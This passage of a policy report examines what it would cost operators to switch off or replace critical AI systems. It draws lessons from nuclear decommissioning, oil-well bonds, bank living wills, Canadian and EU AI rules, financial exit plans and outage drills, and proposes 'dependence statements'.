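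Kim and McGrath (2013), in *Factors Impacting Decommissioning Costs*, found no general link between capacity and total decommissioning cost at eight American nuclear plants, although many early methods had estimated the cost from a plant's size. Trojan and Rancho Seco were the two largest plants and had the lowest totals, perhaps because they had run for the equivalent of less than ten years at full power and left many buildings standing. Staff costs were the largest expense, at 29% to 52% of the total in the five plants that reported them separately, and they grew with the length of the job.

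The time that reversal takes is probably a better starting point for estimating an AI's shutdown cost than the number of users or the licence fee, which are easy to look up and might be the equivalent of plant size. The operator pays for manual work, retraining and parallel systems for as long as the reversal lasts.

The Haddam Neck nuclear plant, also called Connecticut Yankee, cost about $1.2 billion to decommission and $700 million to build, in 2018 dollars, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Collaborative's *Connecticut Yankee*. Its spent fuel is still on the site. Owners also kept revising their estimates until late in the work. Yankee Atomic Electric Company (2005), for example, filed a new one for its plant at Rowe two years before decommissioning was finished.

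### Sellafield

Designers gave little thought to how many of the buildings at Sellafield, the most expensive of Britain's 17 oldest nuclear sites, would be removed. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) gives a forecast cost of £136 billion, with the last buildings due to come down by 2125. That is £21.4 billion more than the 2019 estimate after inflation, according to Civil Service World's *NAO*, or a rise of about 19% in five years. The auditors attribute the increase to newly identified risks, longer expected timescales and more realistic assumptions about efficiency savings.

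Older figures look far smaller partly because of accounting. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2015 the auditors put the cost of cleaning up Sellafield at £53 billion. That was an accounting provision, and provisions usually discount costs that fall far in the future, so a pound due in a century counts for much less than a pound due today. The National Audit Office has also given a discounted cost for Sellafield of £84 billion, which it called highly uncertain. Comparing £53 billion with £136 billion therefore probably exaggerates the growth. The growth was still fast, since the provision rose by more than £15 billion between 2010-11 and 2013-14.

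### Plugging an oil well

An oil company can abandon a well more easily than a utility can abandon a reactor. If the company disappears and its bond doesn't cover the clean-up, officials call the well "orphaned", and the public pays. To prevent this, American law requires a company to post an adequate bond before it disturbs the surface of a federal lease. The company gets the bond back once it has cleaned up.

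Officials seem to have known roughly what it costs to clean up a well. Their estimates averaged $71,000 a well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) examined about 2,150 sites in six states and found that the work had cost an average of about $67,000 a site. The match may be partly luck, because the two figures cover different wells. It also holds only for the average, since nine sites cost more than $1 million each and five cost only $1,000. An agency responsible for thousands of wells can use such an average to budget, but it is of little use to the owner of a single well.

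The bonds were almost unrelated to these costs. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging $2,122 a well, about 3% of the typical clean-up cost. Of the bonds that GAO could match to wells, 84% would have been too small even at a low clean-up cost of $20,000 a well.

The cause was a set of fixed minimums that the bureau had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s. A company could cover all its wells on one lease for $10,000, or all its wells in a state for $25,000, regardless of their number or depth. One bond covered 6,654 wells. The bureau could demand more from risky operators, but 82% of bonds were still at the minimum. A dependence statement could fail in the same way if a hospital published an accurate reversal cost and then set its fallback budget by an old rule of thumb.

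In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bonds to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state. At GAO's averages of about 10 wells per lease bond and 49 per statewide bond, that is roughly $15,000 and $10,000 a well, still far below $67,000. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave operators with statewide bonds another year to comply, until June 2027.

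They may never have to, because the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would restore the old minimum bonds of $10,000 and $25,000, or about $1,000 and $500 a well. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final version. It argues that high bonds tie up capital and that small operators may be unable to get them, because insurers demand collateral and charge high premiums. It also concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. The bureau is considering whether to bring back nationwide bonds, which averaged $671 a well in 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

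The difficulty for small companies is real, but the bureau's answer to the weaker incentive is less convincing. It plans to review each bond at least every five years and raise the inadequate ones. Its policy had already called for reviews that often since 2013, yet five years later most bonds were still at the minimum. A stricter 2024 review policy, which requires full cover from operators whose wells are mostly idle, may work better.

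### Closing a bank

A bank's "living will" is its plan for closing in an orderly way if it fails. In the United States, the largest banks send their plans to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If the two agencies agree that a plan is not credible, the bank has to fix it. A living will is mainly a claim that the bank could close quickly without causing others to fail, rather than a forecast of cost, but that claim depends on forecasts of time, money and other people's behaviour.

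Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions* (2016) describes how the two agencies rejected the plans of five of eight banks in April 2016, including those of JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Of the other three, the FDIC alone faulted Goldman Sachs, the Federal Reserve alone faulted Morgan Stanley, and Citigroup passed with "shortcomings", according to Lincoln Daily News. Each of the eight plans therefore drew criticism from at least one regulator. The five banks had until October to correct their plans, and Zach Fox, a reporter at SNL Financial, noted that regulators could eventually force them to sell parts of their business.

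Derivatives were an especially persistent problem. Large banks hold huge numbers of these contracts, whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. Closing a bank means selling, cancelling or waiting out the contracts while prices move and the other parties protect themselves. In June 2024, eight years after the rejections, the two agencies still found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to do this. Services that come to rely on a bank's or a hospital's AI pose a similar problem, because their owners will also react to a shutdown in ways the operator can't control.

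By then, Credit Suisse, a far larger bank than any that regulators had closed under such a plan, had already failed in Switzerland. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had given the bank full marks for its planning only months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). In March 2023, clients withdrew so much money that the bank risked immediate insolvency, FINMA (2023) reported. The authorities had a plan ready but chose not to use it, a decision that *The failure of a global systemically important bank* (2024) describes. Instead, the government used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS, a larger rival, in a single weekend, and promised billions in public money to cover possible losses, Swissinfo reports.

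That doesn't prove the plan was bad. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of central bankers and regulators, concluded that Switzerland could have wound the bank up under the existing rules, according to finews.asia's *FSB*. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said the preparations gave the authorities options they had not had ten years earlier (FINMA). He may be right, and a government that could credibly close a bank may also get better terms from a buyer. But the bank's full marks showed only that it had prepared, not that officials would trust those preparations in a crisis, and nobody found out whether the plan's forecasts were accurate.

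An AI operator could hesitate for the same reason. A manager with an approved fallback plan may leave a failing AI running because no one has ever carried out the plan. A reversal test would give the manager some grounds for trusting the plan.

The takeover also resembled a supplier switch, in that customers kept their accounts and a rival took over the work. Switzerland can't easily repeat it, because it now has one large bank instead of two. FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised due to takeover* reports that FINMA suspended its annual approval of UBS's emergency plans after finding that absorbing Credit Suisse had created new obstacles. If a whole industry moved from one AI supplier to the last remaining rival, it would have no other supplier to switch to next time.

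Three smaller American banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in the same spring. None was among the eight whose plans the agencies had judged in 2016. The government considered the first two failures dangerous enough to guarantee every deposit at those banks, including those above the insurance limit, and sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase. A rule that required dependence statements only from the largest operators could miss critical services in the same way.

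### What helped, and whether AI has it

No one seems to have compared similar projects with and without each safeguard, so explanations of why some estimates were better than others are partly guesswork. Finished cases clearly helped. Short and colleagues could identify the formula's mistakes because four large plants had been through the process and reported their costs. Well clean-up has thousands of finished cases, which is probably why the average was so close.

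There are very few records of what it cost to replace or remove an AI system. The Pentagon's removal of Claude suggests how long switching suppliers can take, but not what it costs. Records could accumulate fairly quickly, because firms can replace AI models every year or two and could record the cost each time, whereas a reactor runs for decades before anyone dismantles it. Records of full reversals will take longer to accumulate unless operators run tests.

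A reviewer with the power to reject a plan can force improvements, as in 2016, but also needs something to check the plan against. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2003), the NRC had relied on plant owners' own plans for future payments when it reported that every owner appeared to be on track to have enough money. GAO looked at what the owners had recently paid in and found that 20 owners with shares in 31 plants had contributed less than they needed to. For AI, some financial regulators ask for plans to leave a supplier, but there is no sign that any regulator approves or rejects estimates of reversal cost.

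Requiring an owner to deposit the estimated clean-up cost gives the owner a reason to study that cost, but also a reason to keep the estimate low. GAO warned that an operator whose bond is smaller than the clean-up cost may have no incentive to do the work promptly. The fight over federal minimums shows that regulators also face pressure to keep the figures low. A deposit seems most useful when someone other than the payer sets the amount and bases it on the expected cost. AI operators do not normally set money aside for removing a system, so most have had little reason to work out what removal would cost.

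Regular updates were of limited help when they covered only prices. The NRC kept adjusting its formula for wages and burial charges, yet GAO (2012) found that it still rested on information more than 30 years old. Sellafield's estimate rose partly because people kept looking for new risks and found them. The cost of shutting down an AI depends mostly on which services rely on it and how many people can still do the work without it, and both can change within months. Much of this estimate is cheaper to update than one for an old nuclear building, because an operator can log every program that queries the model and count its own trained staff.

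### Keeping the service running

Engineers' estimates of the total cost of dismantling a reactor were wrong by a factor of two, and at one plant by a factor of more than three, even though engineers can measure the concrete, weigh the steel and look up the price of burying both. By the time a reactor is dismantled, other plants are already supplying its customers, so a delay costs money but doesn't cause power cuts.

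An ambulance service has to keep answering calls on the day it removes its AI. The harm to callers who wait longer may outweigh the money spent on the removal, and it depends on how well tired staff follow an unfamiliar procedure on a busy night. That harm is harder to estimate than the cost of concrete work. Lessons from reactors and wells apply mainly to the financial costs, such as new software and recertification.

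Living wills are the closer match because a bank's customers also need it to keep working. Customers have wages and rent to pay, and other firms depend on those payments. The planners have to identify who could take over and estimate how long the bank can last until then. They must also allow for several banks getting into trouble at once, as happened in 2023, because the buyers and public money they were counting on may then be in short supply.

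Removing an AI may be harder than dealing with a failing bank in one respect. UBS could take over Credit Suisse's staff, computers and records together and keep the branches open. An operator that removes an AI loses the system that was doing the work, so its customers will keep their service without a break only if a replacement, or enough trained people, is already in place.

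## What do existing rules ask about AI dependence and exit?

Banks are among the few organisations that already have to plan for losing a technology supplier, a requirement that comes from financial regulation. Some countries also require government offices to assess an AI before using it to make decisions about people. These assessments derive fairly directly from NEPA.

### From NEPA to the algorithmic impact assessment

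Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems through a process similar to environmental impact assessment. They wanted affected communities to have a say in whether and where such systems were acceptable. Canada began requiring algorithmic impact assessments in 2019.

In 2021 the law professor Andrew Selbst described two goals for a duty of this kind. It should make developers consider social effects early enough to change the design, and it should leave a record of what they decided and why. He expected the profit motive and fear of liability to weaken the first goal, because firms would keep a lot of discretion over how they complied. He was more hopeful about the second, since policymakers can learn from a record even when compliance is patchy. Dependence statements could be useful in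 the same way. Even if a hospital ignored its own figures, its statement might still record how many nurses could do the work without AI at the time.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, that the impacts assessors choose to measure must represent real harms as closely as possible, and that some outside body must be able to make developers change the system in response. A statement of reversal cost could fail the first requirement if the operator counted only the financial part. A companion report, *Assembling Accountability* (2021), compared assessments in several fields, including the environment and privacy, and warned against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics.

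Companies and cities have since tried algorithmic impact assessments. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, carried out 107 assessments with staff at a large online company and noted that the industry still lacks a standard method. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, during which a front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot to the public. They think the most important question is how an organisation responds to the evidence, which nobody can tell from the assessment alone.

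### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's duty is the best place to look for a track record. A federal department must complete the assessment when it starts designing an automated decision system and again before using it, and must publish the final version on a government website. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the underlying directive.

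The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Score |
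|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A system with 92 risk points scores 54%, which is Level III, but with enough mitigation points the deduction lowers its score to 78.2, or 46%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the system would then not need approval from the department's most senior official. Much of the mitigation score depends on whether the department has procedures in place, so the deduction has a milder version of the problem that Singh and colleagues found with mitigation in environmental statements.

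The 2023 directive includes reversibility in its scale, describing the typical effects of a Level I decision as "reversible and brief" and those of a Level IV decision as "irreversible and perpetual". But reversibility carries little weight in the questionnaire. In a published assessment, the answer "reversible" scored one point. If the worst answer scores four, as the four levels suggest, an irreversible effect adds only three points more than a reversible one, out of a total of 169. A system in the same assessment got four points for using more than one source of data.

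The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never checked whether a harm can be undone may therefore get a lower score than one that has found that it can't.

### Reversible decisions, irreversible dependence

The published assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. About 300,000 recalculations arrive each year. The model predicts which will leave the benefit unchanged, so that the department can close those and send the rest to officers. The model scored 30 risk points, which put it at Level I.

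The department rated the effects of these decisions as reversible and brief, which is plausible because an officer can recalculate a claim later. But if the department let officers go because the model closed so many cases, switching it off would bring back work that nobody was there to do, even though every decision remained reversible. Conversely, a tool that helps officials decide a handful of deportations a year may do irreversible harm, yet the office could stop using it tomorrow. Unlike the Canadian question, which covers the effects on the claimant or the deportee, a dependence statement would cover the effects on the office.

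Two other questions come closer to dependence. One is whether the project will have major impacts on the number or roles of staff, and the department answered no. The other is what would happen if the department did not deploy the system. The department answered that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner, which added two points. The Government of Canada's *Modifications du texte de l'outil EIA*, a French draft of changes to the questionnaire, includes a stronger option, that the service would be impossible. But this question is about not installing the AI, when the officers are still there. Removing it after five years could have much worse consequences.

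The written answers are also poor. To explain why the effects were reversible, the department gave a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It used the same paragraph to answer five other questions, including why it preferred automation to the alternatives and why the effect on people's rights would be small. It claimed a mitigation point for keeping the information in a closed system with no connection to other systems, but had said earlier that the model would interface with other IT systems. Somebody could check at least one figure, a 90% success rate at identifying claims whose benefits won't change.

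One bad form is weak evidence about the others, but the questionnaire itself leaves limited room for explanation. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment of a system that triages visitor visa applications. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents the department mentioned were not public.

They compared the assessment with Reddit posts by applicants. The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but leaves every refusal to an officer. One pregnant woman wrote that her parents had already been refused visas and that she needed their help by November, when the baby was due. Nothing indicates that the AI influenced that refusal, and the family could apply again. But a second application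 would not help much if the answer came after the birth, so whether an effect counts as reversible depends on how long the person can wait.

### Fallbacks and coverage in Canada

At the higher impact levels, the directive does require something like a fallback. A department must have recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case the system is unavailable. It must also keep its own copy of every released version of any proprietary software it uses for these decisions, which would help if a supplier went out of business. But the continuity plan does not have to include a cost, and the benefits model didn't need a plan because it was at Level I.

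The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments by 2024, five years after the directive took effect. In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 organisations, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The difference between the two counts does not show that departments broke the rules. The count of assessments is older, 44% of the systems in the register were still in development, and 86% were for internal use. The directive covers only decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An AI that kept a government's computer networks running could be critical and still need no assessment.

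The register is in some ways more useful than the assessments for studying dependence, because it names suppliers. Outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems, and Microsoft accounted for 46 systems. A reader can use this to estimate roughly how many systems would be affected if one supplier failed. The register does not record whether anyone could do the work without the AI, and its entries rarely mention how staff are trained.

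Officials have kept revising the questionnaire in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and the team responsible calls the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). A witness who had worked on the directive told Parliament that people had looked for a standard to meet, but nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). The current version has more questions, but its listed subjects do not include the cost of removing a system.

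### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an impact assessment and a power to stop a system, but neither applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

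Article 27 of the original EU AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before first use. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must then report the results to a regulator. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database.

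Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers critical services poorly. It exempts AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, so a power grid operator would not have to write an assessment for such a system. Apart from credit scoring, most of a bank's uses of AI also fall outside the article. The act as a whole exempts systems used only for military purposes.

An ambulance service is different, because the act lists AI that dispatches emergency responders as high-risk. If the invented ambulance service were a public body in the EU, it would have to assess its dispatch AI starting in December 2027. The assessment would explain how the service planned to oversee the AI, but it could leave out how many human dispatchers the service still employed and what it would cost to bring back the others. The act also lets an operator rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the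 AI's maker. This saves work but makes boilerplate more likely, especially since the maker would not know how many dispatchers the operator employed.

There is no record yet of how well these assessments work. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer group CECU asks for public participation and for authorities to review assessments in advance rather than after something goes wrong. The environmental evidence supports advance review, since most of the measured improvement in American impact statements came before the final version.

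Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can disregard or override an output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. This is useful, but "safe state" refers to the AI system, not to the service that relies on it. An ambulance dispatch program can shut down without losing data or sending stray commands while callers wait because nobody knows how to assign the ambulances.

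### Exit plans for financial firms

Financial rules deal much more directly with leaving a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It covers technology services in general, including AI that a firm buys from outside.

Before signing a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the same supplier for other things. Regulators call this concentration risk. The firm must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. It must also have an exit plan, which it tests and reviews, for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it back in-house. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing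 the service.

The transition period would help in a commercial dispute, as a similar overlap helped the Pentagon in 2026, but not if the firm had to stop using a dangerous model immediately.

Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to their supervisors. For suppliers that support critical functions, the standard form has fields for how hard it would be to replace the supplier, how hard it would be to bring the service back in-house, and how serious the impact of stopping the service would be. These fields come closer to a dependence statement than anything in the Canadian questionnaire. But firms answer by picking a grade, such as "easy", "difficult" or "highly complex". A supervisor could not tell from a grade like "highly complex" whether a fallback was worth its price, and the public never sees the answers.

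Early evidence suggests that firms find even filling in the form difficult. The EU's financial supervisors held a trial run in 2024 with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. The checks tested whether the data were complete and consistent, not whether a firm could leave its supplier.

Britain has had similar rules for longer. Since March 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has expected firms to document an exit plan for each material outsourcing contract. The plan must distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed exit", which follows the supplier's failure or insolvency. The firm can plan to move to another supplier or bring the work back in-house.

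A stressed exit is a good model for losing an AI supplier suddenly. It fits less well when an AI quietly gets worse, like the credit-scoring model in Shelby's example, because the supplier is still solvent and willing to continue.

The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, which the PRA drew on, came closest to a reversal cost estimate, saying that a bank should work out the people, money and time its exit plan would need. A bank that did this properly would have most of the figures for a dependence statement, at least for switching suppliers. DORA has governed technology contracts in the EU since 2025, and its text on exit plans does not include this estimate.

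The quality of the plans is hard to judge because firms give them to supervisors in confidence. As with bank living wills, a supervisor can be satisfied with a plan that nobody has ever carried out. DORA requires firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently", but a firm could reasonably take that to mean discussing the plan in a meeting, without switching the service off.

### The American memoranda

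The White House budget office issued two memoranda on federal AI in April 2025, one about use and the other about purchasing. The memorandum on use requires agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefits, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and related costs. Agencies had a year to adopt this and the other minimum practices. They must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but they don't have to publish the assessments.

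An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices and has no waiver must stop using the AI. Agencies may therefore have to shut down important systems, but the budget office does not require them to estimate beforehand what a shutdown would cost.

The purchasing memorandum is about avoiding lock-in to one vendor. Agencies are to seek contract terms on knowledge transfer, on moving data and models to another supplier, and on clear pricing and licensing. At the end of a contract, they should make sure they keep access to their data and anything derived from it. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, so it will take years to reach older ones.

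These terms make sense for switching suppliers. They would have done little for the Pentagon in 2026, because both memoranda exclude national security systems. The terms also would not have preserved the analysts' skills or rebuilt the AI agents that Pentagon developers had made, since a vendor cannot hand over either.

### Which kinds of exit the rules cover

| Rule | Who writes, and who reads | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
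|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessment | Federal departments, for the public | Whether a decision's effects are reversible | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some firms, for a regulator | Risks to people's rights | Starts December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No separate statement; a design duty on makers | Halting the AI safely | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
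| DORA | Financial firms, for supervisors | Supplier switch, or return in-house | In force since January 2025 |
| UK outsourcing rules | Banks and insurers, for supervisors | Supplier switch, or return in-house | In force since March 2022 |
| US memoranda | Federal agencies, mostly for themselves | Rights and safety; terms for a supplier switch | Issued April 2025 |

The financial rules and the American purchasing memorandum cover switching suppliers. None of the rules in the table requires an operator to estimate the cost of full reversal.

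A bank can bring a service back "in-house" by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which means it can leave its supplier and still depend on AI as much as before. The exit duties also apply only when a bank has a contract with a supplier. If a bank builds its own fraud-detection model and dismisses its investigators, it needs no exit plan for the model, although British and EU rules on resilience still require it to prepare for disruption.

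The exit plans, which cover the operator's own dependence, are confidential. The Canadian assessments are public but don't provide this information, because they concern the people affected by a decision. A hospital therefore could not find out from its bank, ambulance service or electricity supplier whether all three planned to fall back on the same company.

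## How could a requirement be designed, and what can be said against it?

A government that wanted dependence statements would need a new rule, and experience with impact statements, clean-up bonds and exit plans suggests what to put in it.

### Who files, and when

The duty should apply only to critical services that would take more than four hours to recover after the operator switched off all their AI at once. Otherwise the few statements that matter would be hard to find among filings about minor tools. The limit has to cover all the AI together, or an operator could become dependent through small purchases that each stay under it. Someone other than the operator should decide which services are exempt, since Australia got very few impact statements when it let the minister proposing a project decide whether it was exempt.

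The statement should be due while the operator can still choose differently. For the invented ambulance service, that means before it dismisses its human dispatchers, which may be long after it installs the AI. If an operator files late, the reviewer should ignore whatever the operator has already dismantled, as Judge Norris required for the oil leases in Montana.

The form should be a page of numbers and dates, to avoid the untestable wording that fills many impact statements. An outside reviewer should be able to reject it, as American regulators rejected five banks' living wills in 2016.

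The operator should also file again when its dependence grows. One lesson of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, is that tests of restarting a dead grid should be mandatory every three years, or after significant changes to voltage control or protection systems. An AI operator could similarly update its statement every year, and sooner if it hands over a new function to the AI, changes the model or loses too many trained staff.

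### Proving that people can take over

A 2026 proposal for the chemical industry would have plants demonstrate that their staff can take over from AI, rather than just promise it. The test is whether a plant could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. In most chemical plants that use AI, it still only advises operators or fine-tunes settings, and separate safety systems can shut a unit down within seconds if pressure or temperature gets too high. The proposal addresses the later risk that staff could forget how to run the process by hand, even if the plant keeps excellent emergency shutdown equipment.

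It has five parts:

- The plant defines in advance what will take control away from the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable settings or an operator's suspicion that something is off.
- The operator at the console can declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist team, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off.
- The plant sets a time limit for getting the unit stable by hand, for example 30 minutes, and tests it.
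- Staff list which tools would disappear with the AI, such as its sorting of alarms, and which would remain.
- After a failure, the AI returns only as an adviser at first, while people run the unit and compare their choices with its suggestions.

The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary exercise on a distillation column that has used AI for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but need much longer. One junior operator has seen it run without the AI only in training slides. The scenario is plausible, but it is not evidence, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody has measured this kind of skill loss across the industry. It also does not say what the drills would cost.

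The third part is the most useful for a dependence statement because it produces a number that can turn out to be wrong. The 72-hour standard suits a hospital more clearly than a chemical plant, because a hospital has to keep treating people, while a plant that can't run by hand can often shut down safely and lose money.

### What drills and outages have measured

The closest real case to the ambulance example is the failure of Britain's emergency number, 999, on 25 June 2023. According to Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), a configuration error began disrupting calls at 6:24 in the morning. BT, the telecoms company that connects 999 calls to the emergency services, had a backup platform, but the first attempt to switch to it failed because the instructions were poorly documented and the team did not know the process. This turned a partial failure into a total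 one. The second attempt worked at 8:50, but the backup could not handle the demand. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed in ten and a half hours. The emergency services confirmed no cases of serious harm, which was partly luck.

A rehearsal would probably have exposed the bad instructions, but a fallback can also pass its tests and then fail. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators pay a few to start without it after a total blackout. South Australia had contracts with two such stations when its whole grid went down on 28 September 2016. At one of them, Quarantine Power Station, a small generator was supposed to start a large one. In the tests, staff connected the two generators before starting the small one, so the voltage rose gradually. During the blackout, the network company connected them when the small generator was already at full voltage, and the surge tripped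 a circuit breaker. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2016), an investigation by the market operator, AEMO, found that the network company had slightly different written procedures for tests and emergencies. AEMO had copies of both, but its staff who worked on the tests did not know they differed.

The other station's diesel generator failed after five seconds, probably because of lightning. The grid recovered anyway through a power line from the neighbouring state, which restored about 40% of available demand within four hours and 80–90% within seven and a half. Quarantine's owner also offered to try restarting the grid with several small generators together. AEMO declined because the method was untested, much as Swiss officials declined to use an untested plan for Credit Suisse.

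Fallbacks fail often enough elsewhere that South Australia does not look like a freak case. During the Texas winter storms, 9 of the state's 13 primary restart generators were not running consistently, and 6 of the 15 secondary ones had outages or lacked fuel, according to NASEO's *The Black Box of Blackstart*. The Texas grid did not collapse completely, so they were not needed to restart it. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some restart units in Spain and Portugal also failed to start. Portugal's transmission system was back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half, going by the times in Power Peak Digest.

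Hospitals provide the best measurements of how much a simple fallback helps. In November 2017, three Swedish emergency departments lost their electronic records for a total of 96 hours when a planned update went wrong. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms happened to be collecting data at the time, which they reported in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019).

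| Department | Backup for tracking patients | Median stay before and after the outage | Median stay during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norrköping | None | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Linköping | Digital ledger | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

The whiteboard may not fully explain why patients at Motala did not wait longer. The department was small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance, and all three departments added staff in different ways. Harder work also helped prevent longer waits at Motala. The share of staff reports describing a high workload rose from 23% to 41%, and staff might not be able to sustain that strain for weeks. The servers lacked the capacity for the new software. A full-scale test would probably have revealed this, but the organisation refused clinical staff's request for one, mainly for lack of resources.

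Length of stay also misses some harms. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) reports 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record among 47 patients when an intensive care unit in London went back to paper without warning. It does not establish how many errors would have occurred with the electronic system, so the increase is unknown.

How much anyone can learn from a drill depends on its conditions. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that switched off its information system for about 90 minutes with 1,936 inpatients. Staff completed emergency prescriptions in an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds, but the hospital chose 2 a.m., warned every department and had only 22 prescriptions to handle. Healthcare Innovation's *Be Prepared*, written after a long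 outage, argues that hospitals should plan to go without their records for days or weeks instead of hours.

A good test of an AI fallback would therefore follow the emergency procedure exactly as written, run at a busy time and occasionally last long enough for people to get tired. The reviewer should choose the date and give short notice, because people can prepare a great deal in advance. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a drill with 600 participants at six hospitals and other sites, who had more than four months to get ready. A drill with that much notice is a sensible way to improve a plan, but it doesn't reliably show whether the plan would work without warning.

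### After a failed test

The law should specify the consequences if a fallback for an AI system fails, and they should apply even if the provider did everything required of it. Both of South Australia's contracted restart services were unavailable when the state needed them. Yet the Australian Energy Regulator's *The Black System Event Compliance Report* concluded that the owner of Quarantine, one of the two services, had met its obligations because it had followed directions and complied with its contract. That may have been fair to the company, but it means that a provider can meet its obligations without delivering the service.

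If an operator's fallback fails its test, the regulator could forbid it to dismiss trained staff, retire old equipment or give the AI new functions until the operator passes a repeat test. After a second failure, the operator would have to hire or retrain people by a fixed date. It would be wrong to order the operator to switch off the AI, since it would then have to rely on the fallback that had just failed.

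The operator should also set money aside, because a fallback that depends on the yearly budget will tempt every new manager to cut it. The ambulance service could put the money for its dispatchers and drills into an account reserved for them. The regulator should set the amount and revise it regularly, or it may stay the same for decades, as the minimum bonds for American oil wells did.

### A completed statement

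Suppose the ambulance service has used its dispatch AI since 2027 and now wants to dismiss the dispatchers it has kept as a fallback. The figures are invented but match the earlier example.

| Item | Entry, April 2029 |
|---|---|
| Decision still open | Dismissing the fallback dispatchers on 1 September 2029 |
| Functions handed over | Ranking calls by urgency, choosing ambulances, moving idle ambulances between stations |
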